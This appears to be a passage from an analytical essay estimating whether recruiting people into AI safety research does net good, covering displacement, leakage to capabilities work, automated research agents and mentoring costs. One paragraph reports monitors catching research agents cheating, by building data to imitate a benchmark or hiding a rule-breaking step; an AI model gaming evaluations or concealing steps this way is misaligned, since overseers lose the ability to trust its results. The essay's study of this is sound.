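Once double counting is removed, the effect of recruiting people can be compared with a direct effect, such as the influence of induction heads on H3. If that influence brought dangerous AI forward by one month, a safety field of 1,000 people would lose about 83 person-years of work. Suppose the induction heads paper also attracted recruits who would each spend five years in the field. If 80% stay in safety research and none would have done it otherwise, each recruit adds an average of four years of safety work, and 21 recruits make up for the lost month.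 If half would have done other safety research anyway, the average falls to a year and a half, and 56 recruits are needed.

These figures leave out leakage. Including it would hardly change them if leavers are average capabilities researchers. But if each leaver is worth 50 average ones, and capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers by ten to one, the number of recruits needed rises from 56 to about 220.

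A month is probably far too much to attribute to one paper, which was only one of the H3 designers' sources. If the paper brought dangerous AI forward by a day, two recruits would be enough to offset that, even with half displaced. Such a well-known paper could easily have attracted two people, but it is much less likely to have attracted 220 who would not have come otherwise. The calculation therefore depends at least as much on how far the paper brought dangerous AI forward as on what happened to the recruits.

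### How automated research changes the values

All of these values are based on people doing the research. That was already less true in 2026 than when MATS proposed its exchange rate in 2023. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how coding agents are speeding up the company's work. In October, agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

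Beginners are the most exposed to automation. In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, said he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that by September, OpenAI had announced an automated research intern that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

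If agents make junior researchers half as valuable in both safety and capabilities work, S, A and C all halve, so V also halves and keeps its sign. Automation can reverse the sign only if it affects some of these values more than others.

Automation could raise C for leavers who direct many agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. Someone who leaves a small safety organisation for a frontier lab may gain control of far more automated labour. Agents also remain weak at some of the work a leaver might do. EconoTimes reported that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. The physicist would therefore still be hard to replace on her new team.

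Safety research has also become easier to automate where its results are easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten problems that benchmarks already measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and built on whatever worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Those ideas covered seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

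An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues therefore did not treat this as a direct contest, and proposed that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

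Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. A recruit who would mainly have contributed a new training method for a well-measured problem is therefore worth less than before. People who can tell whether a benchmark measures the right thing may be worth more, because agents will now pursue whatever it measures. In 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, monitors caught agents cheating, for example by building training data to imitate a benchmark or by hiding a step that broke the rules. Someone had to design the checks that found these runs, which the study excluded.

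Models are less reliable when they have to decide which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between AI safety proposals in pairs that experienced researchers had already scored. The best model they tested agreed with the researchers' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. It agreed with them on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it, but they thought future models could close the gap with researchers.

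Before they discussed the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues reached the human benchmark of 77% by letting them talk, keeping only strong preferences and selecting pairs of proposals with clearly different scores. An ordinary safety recruit may therefore have much less good judgement to contribute than the 77% suggests.

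AI models' poor judgement could also slow automated capabilities research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with human research in four areas, including machine learning systems and code generation. Models could often find the directions a research community was pursuing, but were worse at turning them into the concrete approaches people chose. Human experts rated the proposals closest to human papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. So people with good judgement are still valuable in both interpretability and capabilities research, and it could be especially harmful when one of them leaves the first for the second.

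Recruiting programmes may have to change whom they look for. Kidd described three types of researcher to The Cognitive Revolution: connectors define new research agendas, iterators develop them through experiments, and amplifiers help teams grow. Safety organisations have mostly wanted iterators, but demand is starting to shift as the organisations grow and coding agents make engineering easier. Quick experiments have drawn many people to interpretability, and these are the easiest work to hand to an agent. People who only enjoy running them will add less than they would have in 2023, while someone who can judge whether an explanation is true could supervise many agents.

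Kidd also gave a reason to value slow, fundamental research. A project that would take people decades might take AI systems much less time if people had already worked out what to ask for. On this view, an attempt to understand neural networks completely could be useful even if its current researchers never come close to finishing. That would raise S for basic interpretability work, provided the AI systems that continued the work were trustworthy enough.

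Shorter timelines also affect leakage. If human researchers matter much less after March 2028, a recruit who starts in December 2026 has about 15 months to contribute. Someone who needs a year of training would do little good, and what they do in 2035 would hardly matter. A funder would then mostly need to know what happens in the first few years, which existing surveys cover. If human judgement stays valuable for longer, the ten-year rows of the table matter again.

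### Which assumptions reverse the sign

Displacement can make V negative even if nobody moves to capabilities research. If 80% of recruits stay, V is negative when more than 80% of recruits would have done equally valuable safety research anyway. If interpretability is worth only 0.8 times as much as other safety research, that threshold falls to 64%. A programme that recruits mainly from people already applying for safety fellowships could plausibly exceed 64%, but one that recruits physicists probably wouldn't.

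For leakage alone to make V negative, it would have to be worse than the early surveys suggest, or leavers would have to do many times more harm than stayers do good. But moderate values can together make V negative. Suppose half of the recruits are displaced, 10% leave for capabilities research, and each leaver does four times as much harm as a stayer does good. If *q* is zero, V = 0.3S − 0.4S = −0.1S. If one recruit in ten would have gone into equally harmful capabilities research anyway, the 0.4S loss disappears and V is +0.3S.

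Averages can also hide a negative value, because the most able recruits may be the most likely to have entered safety research anyway. Suppose a tenth of recruits each do ten times as much good as each of the rest, and that 70% of this tenth would have done other safety research, compared with 20% of the rest. Multiplying the average good per recruit by the overall share who would not otherwise have done safety research gives a gain about 40% larger than calculating the two groups separately. A programme that seemed to have a comfortable margin could lose most of it when the groups are separated.

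The formula also leaves out the work given up to train a recruit. Experienced mentors volunteer their time at MATS, and people there consider strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. If mentoring one fellow takes two months of a mentor's research time, and the mentor does five times as much good in a year as the fellow will, the lost research is worth ten months of the fellow's work. That loss is small if the fellow stays for many years, but a displaced fellow who adds only three-tenths of a year annually would take almost three years to make it up. In its September advertisement, MATS asked for estimates of the value of one more mentor as well as one more fellow, and the same calculation should include both.

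Programmes could do much more to measure the probabilities. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Someone responded that MATS could choose at random among its best applicants for one round. A MATS representative objected that mentors would not accept fellows they had not chosen, and that results would take 6 to 18 months when there might be only a few years left. Following up applicants who narrowly missed a place would avoid the objection because it would leave selection unchanged.

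Such a comparison would help estimate *a*, *w*, *l* and *q*, but it couldn't show how C compares with S. Two funders with the same career data could still disagree about the sign of the net estimate if only one of them expected today's safety methods to work on much more capable systems.
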